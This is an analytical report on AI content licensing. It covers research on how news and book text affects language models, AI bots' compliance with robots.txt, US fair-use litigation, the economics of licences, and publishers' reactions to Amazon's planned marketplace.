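The Norwegian government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, and the country's National Library had most of the relevant books and newspapers in digital form. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on two collections of text, with the publishers' consent. The smaller collection had 40 billion words from sources such as web pages, Wikipedia and government reports. The larger one, with 82 billion words, added publishers' books and newspapers, along with more foreign-language text to keep the proportions similar.

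Both models trained for the same number of steps. On 28 Norwegian tasks, including translation, summarising and general knowledge, the model with publishers' text scored 6.73% higher on average. The researchers also took the model trained on the smaller collection and continued training it on particular kinds of text:

| Text added | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
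| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Training on newspapers improved results here, but the comparison slightly favors it. These models had 10,000 more training steps than the model they were compared with, and no model was trained for the same extra steps on free text. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer training, although the fiction result shows that longer training doesn't always help.

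The researchers in Norway also found that publishers' text made very little difference when they started from Mistral 7B, an existing model. This result matters more to commercial AI firms, because the large ones are closer to this situation than to a laboratory starting from nothing. The effect may have been small because a model gains less from new text once it has seen a great deal of other text, or because Mistral had already trained on similar material.

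Newer evidence comes from Sweden. Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026), in *Reading the News*, continued the training of Ministral 3 8B, another Mistral model, on 14.6 million articles from the publisher Bonnier News, where Borggren works. The scores below are for a version trained with a method that limits how far the model can drift from the original:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six newsroom tasks | 41.59 | 44.47 |
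| General-knowledge quiz (one of the six) | 60.12 | 71.36 |
| Facts about Sweden | 20.62 | 42.24 |
| General Swedish tests | 58.73 | 57.39 |

The model's score on Swedish facts doubled. It also got better at writing headlines and summaries, but slightly worse at sorting articles by topic and at the general tests.

The gains can't all be credited to Bonnier's articles, because 30% of the training text was computer code and English and Swedish text from an open collection. In trials with a smaller model, training on the articles alone lowered the average newsroom score from 39.73 to 36.98, while the full mixture raised it to 41.48. Adding the free Swedish text, which included Wikipedia, consistently improved the quiz results. The researchers didn't train a model on the free text alone, so the articles' own contribution is unknown.

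Free text is far more plentiful in English, so an English-language publisher will find it harder to argue that AI firms need its content. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without websites that refuse AI crawlers, and found no significant difference in performance. The models were small enough for a university to afford, and the researchers warned that the gap could widen as more sites refuse.

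News publishers have used a similar point in court. In a brief of 23 October 2026, they argued that OpenAI's and Microsoft's own experts admit that the models didn't need news articles to generalise, meaning to handle material they had not seen before. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the argument, which is meant to show that the companies had no good reason to copy the articles. The same argument could make it harder for publishers to persuade AI firms to pay for news. A model may still need news to know about particular people and events, as the Swedish results suggest. Publishers in smaller languages can make that case best, and they are also among those that have mostly missed out on direct deals.

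### What it adds to grounded answers

News should be worth more for grounding than for training because it is still current when used, unless the facts are available everywhere, as with Kolar's sports score. A publisher can charge for grounding when it has something free sources lack, such as an investigation, a specialist database or a quick account of a court hearing that few reporters attended.

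There is little public research on how much premium content improves AI answers. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), a study of Google's ordinary search, Gemini and AI Overviews, found that sites blocking Google's AI crawler were significantly less likely to appear as sources in AI answers than in ordinary search results. The study counted citations but did not grade the answers. Google may have found equally good substitutes for the missing sites, or it may have given worse answers that few users noticed. The paper also predicts that AI search will help niche sites at the expense of popular ones, which would hurt famous newspapers that charge extra for their name.

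AWS could settle much of this with an experiment on Bedrock. It could have a model answer 1,000 questions using free sources, then again with licensed articles added, and have experts grade the answers without knowing which sources the model had used. The results would probably vary widely by subject, and buyers could use them to decide which licences to consider.

### How often AI bots ignore publishers' restrictions

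Most of the public data on unauthorised fetching comes from TollBit, which sells tools for monitoring and charging bots and so benefits when publishers are alarmed. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reported that 13.26% of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages disallowed by robots.txt, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping* reported that the share had reached 30% by the fourth quarter, and 42% for ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question.

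The ninefold increase in violations in a year may overstate how much bots' behavior changed. Many publishers added restrictions over the same period, so a bot that behaved exactly as before would break more rules. However, TollBit can count only the bots it identifies, so it misses those that pass for human readers.

OpenAI also disputes that every such request is a violation. Its documentation says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same view of its page-fetching bot, while Anthropic says all its bots obey robots.txt. PPC Land (2026) reports that TollBit counts any request for a forbidden page, whatever the operator's policy. For the first half of 2026, TollBit found that about 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached forbidden pages. That figure covers one region and one type of bot, so it doesn't show that the 30% has halved.

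TollBit's latest sample covers 3,906 publishers, including 456 in Europe. TollBit found that bots ignored the typical European site's restrictions nearly three times as often as the typical North American site's, and that the median European site had four times as many AI fetches. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reported that Cloudflare and DataDome did not find the same gap in traffic, and that Cloudflare recorded more bot requests in North America. The mix of publishers that use TollBit may explain some of the difference.

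There is no good public figure for the share of requests that AI firms pay for. TollBit said that bots ran into its paywall about 360% more often in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first, but a bot that meets a paywall may leave without paying.

It is also unclear whether licensing deals reduce scraping. Digiday's headline suggests that they don't, but the figure it gives for sites with deals is readers' click-through rate from AI products, which fell from 8.8% to 1.33% during 2025. That shows that a deal didn't protect a publisher's traffic, but it doesn't measure how often bots fetched the publisher's pages. A deal could even increase fetching, since the AI firm now has permission, and it doesn't restrain firms that haven't signed.

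One trend in TollBit's data is encouraging for a marketplace that sells grounding. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, AI firms' fetching for training fell by about 15%, while their fetching to answer questions, a kind of access that publishers can sell repeatedly, rose by about 33%.

### Companies that already pay for scraped articles

Many businesses buy publishers' text from companies that scraped it. The media analyst Matthew Scott Goldstein identified 21 such vendors and more than 70 paying customers, including IBM, Salesforce, Apple and AWS. Publishers earn nothing from these sales, according to Digiday's *New data shows publishers face growing AI bot, third-party scraper activity*. Goldstein put the industry at $1 billion, a figure from the research firm Mordor Intelligence. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, gives the same estimate,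 which may well come from the same source.

These customers are paying for a service that finds pages, gets past obstacles and returns clean text. Goldstein concludes from this that a licensed marketplace would not need to create demand, but the payments show demand only for that service. The customers might pay a little more for the same service with permission, but nobody knows how much. A marketplace that offers the rights without the convenience could lose customers to the scrapers.

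AWS is on Goldstein's list, so it would be promoting licensed content while buying from a vendor of unlicensed content. The list doesn't show what AWS bought or how AWS used it. You.com is on the list of vendors and is also taking part in Cloudflare's trial of paying publishers. TollBit found You.com's bot on forbidden pages at nearly half of the European sites that had named the bot. An AI firm can apparently pay some publishers while ignoring the instructions of others.

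Publishers can make scraping more expensive by blocking bots at the network level, which doesn't rely on bots to comply. People Inc. and The Atlantic now admit only approved bots. TollBit (2026), which sells an alternative to scraping, argues that AI developers already spend heavily on unreliable scraping systems. However, news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers and Wharton reported by PPC Land. A small publisher may not be able to absorb that loss while it waits for AI firms to start paying.

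### What US courts have decided

American law allows some copying without the owner's permission under a rule called fair use. Judges weigh four factors and have decided AI cases mainly on two: whether the copy serves a different purpose from the original, and whether it harms the original's market.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. This is less than the $5,000 a title that HarperCollins has charged for a licence, though Anthropic also had legal bills and the settlement covered only past conduct. Alsup allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them, which may help explain why Amazon buys and scans books too. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey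 v. Meta*, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. Chhabria suggested that others might win by showing that AI-written works were flooding the market.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence, a startup, had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by training a legal search tool on material derived from the company's Westlaw service. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described the decision as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross's tool competed directly with Westlaw, and the court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

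Lawyers disagree about how broadly the decision applies. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues for a broad reading on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, a group of copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court protected the Westlaw summaries too strongly. The decision doesn't bind courts in New York, and a chatbot that answers questions on every subject competes less directly with a newspaper than Ross did with Westlaw.

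The New York case matters most to news publishers. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers have joined the litigation. On 4 September 2026 both companies asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule in their favour without a trial. The US government supports their fair use defence on training, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Stein had not ruled by 2 November, when Rijo (2026) reviewed the filings in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. He apparently still had not ruled in early December.

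The publishers have strong evidence that AI answers replace visits to their sites. *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%* (Rijo, 2026) cites an unsealed brief in which Microsoft's own data showed that people clicked through to Times sites 87% to 93% less often from Bing Chat than from ordinary Bing search. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that anyone who wants to use paywalled material should license it. Microsoft answers that Copilot rarely copies. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that only 59,545 of 8.2 million conversations, or 0.7%, shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content. Both findings can be true, because most Copilot conversations have nothing to do with news, and an answer can save someone a visit to a newspaper's site without repeating 16 of its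 words.

Stein could treat training and grounding differently. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, proposed this in a brief that supports neither side. The foundation thinks training ChatGPT's models is likely fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. If Stein agreed, AI firms would have less reason to buy training rights and more reason to buy access for grounding, which is what Microsoft's marketplace sells.

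The possible damages are large. The publishers argue that the law entitles them to damages for each article, and the Times alleges that the companies copied 944,655 of its works. The usual legal minimum is $750 a work, so if every one of them qualified, the total would be:

944,655 × $750 = about $708 million

That is about 35 years of the reported Amazon fee, at the low estimate of $20 million a year. Avoiding even a 10% chance of such a loss would be worth $71 million. But a new licence removes this risk only if the publisher also gives up its claims over past copying. Few publishers could threaten a claim this large, and a local newspaper that never registered its copyright would have trouble claiming even the minimum.

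### When a licence is worth buying

An AI firm that cares only about money should buy a licence if:

**price < gain in quality + expected legal cost avoided + technical cost avoided**

The gain in quality is the extra profit from better answers. The expected legal cost is the chance of losing a lawsuit multiplied by what the loss would cost. The technical cost covers scraping software, vendors' fees and repairs when a publisher changes its site. All these amounts depend on what the firm would do without the licence. The licence has to be better for the firm than scraping the same articles, which would make its answers nearly as good but carry a legal risk, and better than doing without them, which avoids that risk but makes the product worse.

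Suppose a software company wants to add a tax journal to its AI assistant for accountants. Scraping the journal would cost $20,000 a year, and a licensed feed would be worth another $5,000 because it has fewer missing pages. A lawsuit would cost $1 million if the company lost. If it left the journal out and used free government guidance instead, it would lose $50,000 in profit. The most it would pay for a licence then depends on the law:

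| Legal position | Chance of losing | Licence's value compared with scraping | Licence's value compared with doing without | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts permit fetching | 0% | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Unclear | 4% | $65,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Courts forbid fetching | 15% | $175,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

A ruling for AI firms would halve the price the journal could charge, but a ruling for publishers would not raise it, because the company would drop the journal rather than pay more than $50,000. Legal victories therefore can't raise the price of content above what it is worth to AI firms, and news that is available everywhere may be worth almost nothing to them.

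Low prices can make licensing worthwhile for an AI firm even if the courts permit fetching. At a tenth of a cent a page, the lowest rate Rijo reported, the company could license a million pages for $1,000, far less than it would spend on scraping, though the journal would earn very little.

AI firms have found some licences worth buying. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have all signed deals with publishers. It is unclear from these deals how much the firms paid for better answers and how much to avoid lawsuits. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, thinks large deals are slowing down. A firm defending itself in court also has a reason to hold back from buying licences because, as Rubin points out, a paid licence helps to show that a market exists.

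A marketplace can help by cutting the cost of making a deal, which the buyer pays on top of the price. If the tax journal asks for $40,000 and the software company would spend $15,000 on lawyers to negotiate a contract, the total is $55,000 and the company doesn't buy. With a standard licence that costs $1,000 to review, the total is $41,000 and the company buys, with no change in the law or the journal's quality.

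## What publishers and their advisers expect from Amazon

Publishers mostly welcomed the February report, although the marketplace had no public terms, prices or buyers. Most of those who commented sell content or advise companies that do, and their statements show what they want and fear from Amazon rather than how the marketplace would perform.

### More competition for publishers' content

Mark Howard, chief operating officer of Time, told Digiday that the open web needs more ways for AI companies to get content and pay for it. He expected both startups and large companies with "a lot of engineering firepower" to help. Amazon is already a customer of Time, which supplies content for Alexa+.

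How much publishers gain from another marketplace depends mainly on whether it attracts new buyers. Suppose AI firms spend $10 million a year in one marketplace that keeps 20%, leaving publishers $8 million. If a second marketplace splits the same $10 million and competition cuts both commissions to 10%, publishers get $9 million, minus the cost of dealing with another operator. If Amazon also persuades Bedrock customers to spend another $10 million, publishers get $18 million, minus that same cost.

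Scott Messer told Digiday that Amazon's arrival brings "a heavyweight into the ring" but isn't significant for publishers' fears of losing traffic to AI Overviews and ChatGPT. Amazon's marketplace won't lead someone who reads an answer on Google to visit the publisher's site. Payments might replace some of the lost income, but if a site earns 2 cents in advertising per visit and half a cent per paid fetch, it needs four paid fetches to make up for each lost visit.

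### The gatekeeper argument

In a comment about Microsoft rather than Amazon, David Buttle, founder of the consultancy DJB Strategies, told Digiday that if Microsoft came to control publishers' access to buyers, the temptation and shareholder pressure to exploit that position would be "immense". He cited Google, which gained its power over publishers gradually, as a precedent. He thinks Google could not run AI Overviews as it does if publishers had somewhere else to distribute their work.

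David Buttle handled AI licensing negotiations for the Financial Times and sits on the board of the Independent Publishers Alliance, according to *David Buttle*, a profile from the British trade body AOP. He is also a project lead for SPUR, a publishers' coalition that is writing shared licensing standards, according to the Reuters Institute. SPUR would have more influence in a market with several operators than in one where a single company wrote the rules.

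The warning also applies to Amazon, though it has no such position in content licensing yet. Its affiliate programme, which pays sites for sending shoppers to its store, shows the risk to publishers of depending on it. AdExchanger's *Writing Content For The Robots*, citing Adweek, reports that Amazon cut its rates and ended bonuses for high-performing publishers. Some publishers' forecasts of their income from Amazon fell by 50%, while others barely changed. Amazon replied that it values its affiliate partners and works hard to help them succeed. In a marketplace, most of the money would come from other companies, so Amazon would hold power through its commission, rules and search rankings.

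The analyst firm Creative Strategies saw a similar risk in AWS's June launch of AI traffic monetization. Its *The Web Was Not Built for Agents* argues that Amazon habitually builds an intermediary service that others need, then embeds it until switching becomes costly. Under the standard customer agreement that AWS (2026) updated in June, it can raise fees with 30 days' notice and change other terms by posting a new version.

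AWS has also made commitments that partly answer the worry. In service terms updated in May, AWS (2026) promises not to use a customer's content, or usage data tied to that customer's account, to compete with the customer's products. If this covered the marketplace, Amazon could not study a rival's purchases to improve Alexa. It is less clear that the promise would stop Amazon from using the same data to bargain with a publisher. Layser told AdExchanger that any market for content should be built to benefit publishers, and supported open standards, which would make it easier to leave.

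### Selling through several marketplaces

Buttle's remedy is competition between several marketplaces. Publishers can often sell through more than one because many of their licences aren't exclusive, and buyers can also use more than one. Yahoo, already a customer of Microsoft's marketplace, became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective in November (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

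The work involved may still keep small publishers out of most marketplaces, because each marketplace may need its own feed, contract and accounts. Suppose this takes $5,000 of staff time a year per marketplace. A magazine group that earns $100,000 from each of four marketplaces will join them all. A local newspaper that could earn $8,000 from the largest and $2,000 from each of the others would profit only from joining the largest. If thousands of small publishers join only that one, it will have the best catalogue, attract more buyers and start to become a gatekeeper.

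Shared standards of the kind SPUR is writing would lower these costs, as would collective licences, which cover many publishers at once. Publishers' Licensing Services has opened a collective licensing scheme in Britain, according to *Can content licensing marketplaces level the playing field?* (Duque, 2026), a post on the blog of the licensing firm Newstex. It is harder for publishers to charge bots through several providers, because AWS's tool works only on CloudFront and most sites use one delivery network.

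Even if every publisher sold on every marketplace, buyers might use only one. A bank that keeps its data, AI tools and billing on AWS may buy content only there. Publishers could then reach that bank only through AWS, which could charge them more without losing the bank's business. Buttle's remedy therefore works only if buyers are also willing to use several marketplaces.

One way to bypass the operators is to let customers use their existing subscriptions with AI assistants, an idea that Matt Rogerson, head of policy at the Financial Times, discussed with Digiday. An assistant would check that a user subscribes to a newspaper, then use the newspaper's paywalled articles to answer that user's questions. The newspaper would keep the customer and set the price, whichever cloud the assistant ran on.

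### Could AWS ban stolen content?

Messer suggested to Digiday that AWS could ban AI firms that use "stolen content", which other marketplace operators had not done. AWS's contracts already keep piracy sites such as The Pirate Bay off its servers, Messer said, and the ban could be extended to these firms. A company that runs its whole business on AWS would have a lot to lose. The idea addresses a problem that the lawyer Alan Chapell described to Digiday: "right now, the black market is the marketplace."

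The acceptable use policy, which AWS (2021) last updated in July 2021, doesn't mention copyright, piracy or AI. It prohibits illegal activity and using AWS "to violate the rights of others". AWS's more specific powers are in its service terms and customer agreement:

| AWS's power | When it applies | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Remove content, or suspend service if it can't | AWS reasonably believes the content infringes someone's rights | Usually two business days |
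| Close an account | Repeat infringement, "in appropriate circumstances" | None stated |
| Suspend access | AWS reasonably determines that the use could expose it or others to liability | Immediate |
| End the contract | Any reason | 30 days |

AWS could therefore act against an infringing AI firm today. Messer's wording would make AWS's position clearer but add little to its powers. Customers also promise that they or their licensors own all rights in the content they put on AWS. If that promise is read literally, an AI firm breaks it by storing scraped articles without a licence, even if a court would call the copying fair use. AWS is unlikely to read it that way, because much of the AI industry would be in breach. Its largest customers may also have negotiated different contracts.

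AWS would have to decide what counts as stolen, at least until a court ruled. Suppose a newspaper complains that an AI search startup has copied 50,000 of its articles onto AWS. AWS has agreed not to access customers' content except to run its services or comply with the law, so it would probably rely on the newspaper's evidence and the startup's defense of fair use. AWS could wait for a judgment, which might come years too late, or accept the newspaper's word and risk shutting down a lawful business.

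The decision would be easier if the startup's answers reproduced the articles. Pachal reports that the US Justice Department, even while supporting AI firms on training, conceded that an output "reconstructing and disseminating" a copyrighted work may not be transformative, a quality that favours fair use. The remedy is also simpler, because the startup could delete the stored articles within two days.

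AWS could sometimes avoid the copyright question by looking at how a bot behaves. Its acceptable use policy also forbids violating the security or availability of other people's computers and networks. That might cover a bot that overloads a website or breaks through its defences, regardless of how it uses the articles.

Amazon would risk far more revenue by cutting off a large AI firm than it could earn in commission. If the marketplace sold $40 million of content a year and AWS kept 20%, its share would be $8 million. An AI firm that spent $1 billion a year on AWS computing would bring in 125 times as much. Amazon also sells some large AI firms' products. It announced on 2 December that customers could run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centres through AWS (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership*, 2026). ChatGPT Enterprise has been on sale in AWS Marketplace since November,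 according to Newsroom America, while The New York Times is suing OpenAI.

Amazon's relationship with Anthropic suggests that it would be reluctant to carry out the threat. Amazon has expanded their partnership since the 2025 ruling against Anthropic's library of pirated books, though it is unclear whether Anthropic kept any of those books on AWS. The threat would be more believable against small scraping companies, but they could move to another cloud. AWS would also have to review its own suppliers, since it appears on Goldstein's list of companies that buy from scrapers.

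### Reactions since the June launch

On the day AWS launched AI traffic monetization, Amazon previewed Amazon Content Partners, a programme for independent websites. It opened the programme to all eligible US sites on 6 October. According to Amazon, members get AWS's bot controls, access to its advertising services, $100 a month in hosting credits and an extra 1% commission on eligible affiliate sales. In return, they let Amazon keep accessing their content. They can leave at any time.

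This is much closer to a standard offer for small publishers than anything known about the reported marketplace, but members receive benefits instead of a licence fee. Suppose a birdwatching site sends Amazon $50,000 of eligible sales a year. If the extra 1% means one percentage point, the site earns another $500. The credits are worth up to $1,200 if the site needs the hosting. Amazon didn't specify in its announcement what it may do with the site's content.

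Amazon quoted three members, all positive. Matt Dartez of Archidekt, a site for players of the card game Magic: The Gathering, said that AI traffic had slowed the site's servers and distorted its visitor figures, and that the programme had already brought it more advertising demand. Mike Marshall, who runs the birdwatching site FeatherQuest, was happy for AI to learn from the site's work because Amazon had asked permission. Danielle Lamoureux of MillenniMama, a site for mothers, looked forward to more control over AI's use of its content. Amazon chose these members, and none gave an income figure.

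Scott Purcell, co-founder of the Australian publisher Man of Many, was much less hopeful about licensing in general. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), he noted that the data company Bright Data sells scraped news articles from $250 per 100,000 records, or a quarter of a cent each. At that rate, Man of Many's archive of more than 10,000 articles would be worth about $25. That is a good guide to what a buyer could pay for scraped copies instead of a licence, but it understates what the publisher could earn, because a licence includes permission and the publisher can sell it repeatedly. Purcell expects the money to be in new, original reporting. Man of Many already has a revenue-sharing deal with ProRata.

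British publishers sounded keener in April, when about 60 senior representatives met in London. Ponsford (2026), in *AI content marketplaces can’t come soon enough for news publishers*, called the promise of such marketplaces the "elephant in the room". The discussions were off the record, so it is hard to tell how many attendees were as enthusiastic as the headline suggests or had Amazon in mind.

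A coalition of American publishers backed Amazon in a legal dispute with Perplexity over AI agents that pass for human users, according to Playwire's *Publishers Back Amazon Against Perplexity in AI Agent Dispute* (2026). That doesn't mean they would accept Amazon's terms for selling their work.

Authors have mostly expressed their views in court. Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026) counts at least 15 lawsuits by authors against AI companies and roughly 10 by publishers, though some publishers are also forming partnerships with them. An author would want to know whether a publisher could list a book without asking and how the two would split the money. According to Publishers Weekly's *Microsoft, Amazon Plan AI Content Marketplaces*, the book trade also has alternatives to Amazon, including Copyright Clearance Center and the startup Created by Humans.

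### The missing buyers

No AI firm appears to have said publicly whether it would buy content through Amazon, so publishers and their advisers can only guess at what buyers would prefer. OpenAI or Google might be wary of letting a competitor see their purchases, while a startup might care more about convenience.

Brian Morrissey, who writes the media newsletter The Rebooting, suggests that AI firms have shown little interest because most content isn't unique. As Pachal relays it, a publisher may have the world's best enchilada recipe, but an AI product needs only one enchilada recipe. This is a problem for Messer's hope that marketplaces will do for publishers what Spotify did for music after Napster, the file-sharing service. An AI firm may settle for the cheapest good recipe, whereas listeners who want a particular song won't usually accept a different one.

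Businesses that build their own AI tools on Bedrock are also missing from the discussion. A bank's technology chief could say whether its staff need licensed news in their AI assistant, and whether the bank would pay extra for articles it already gets through subscriptions.
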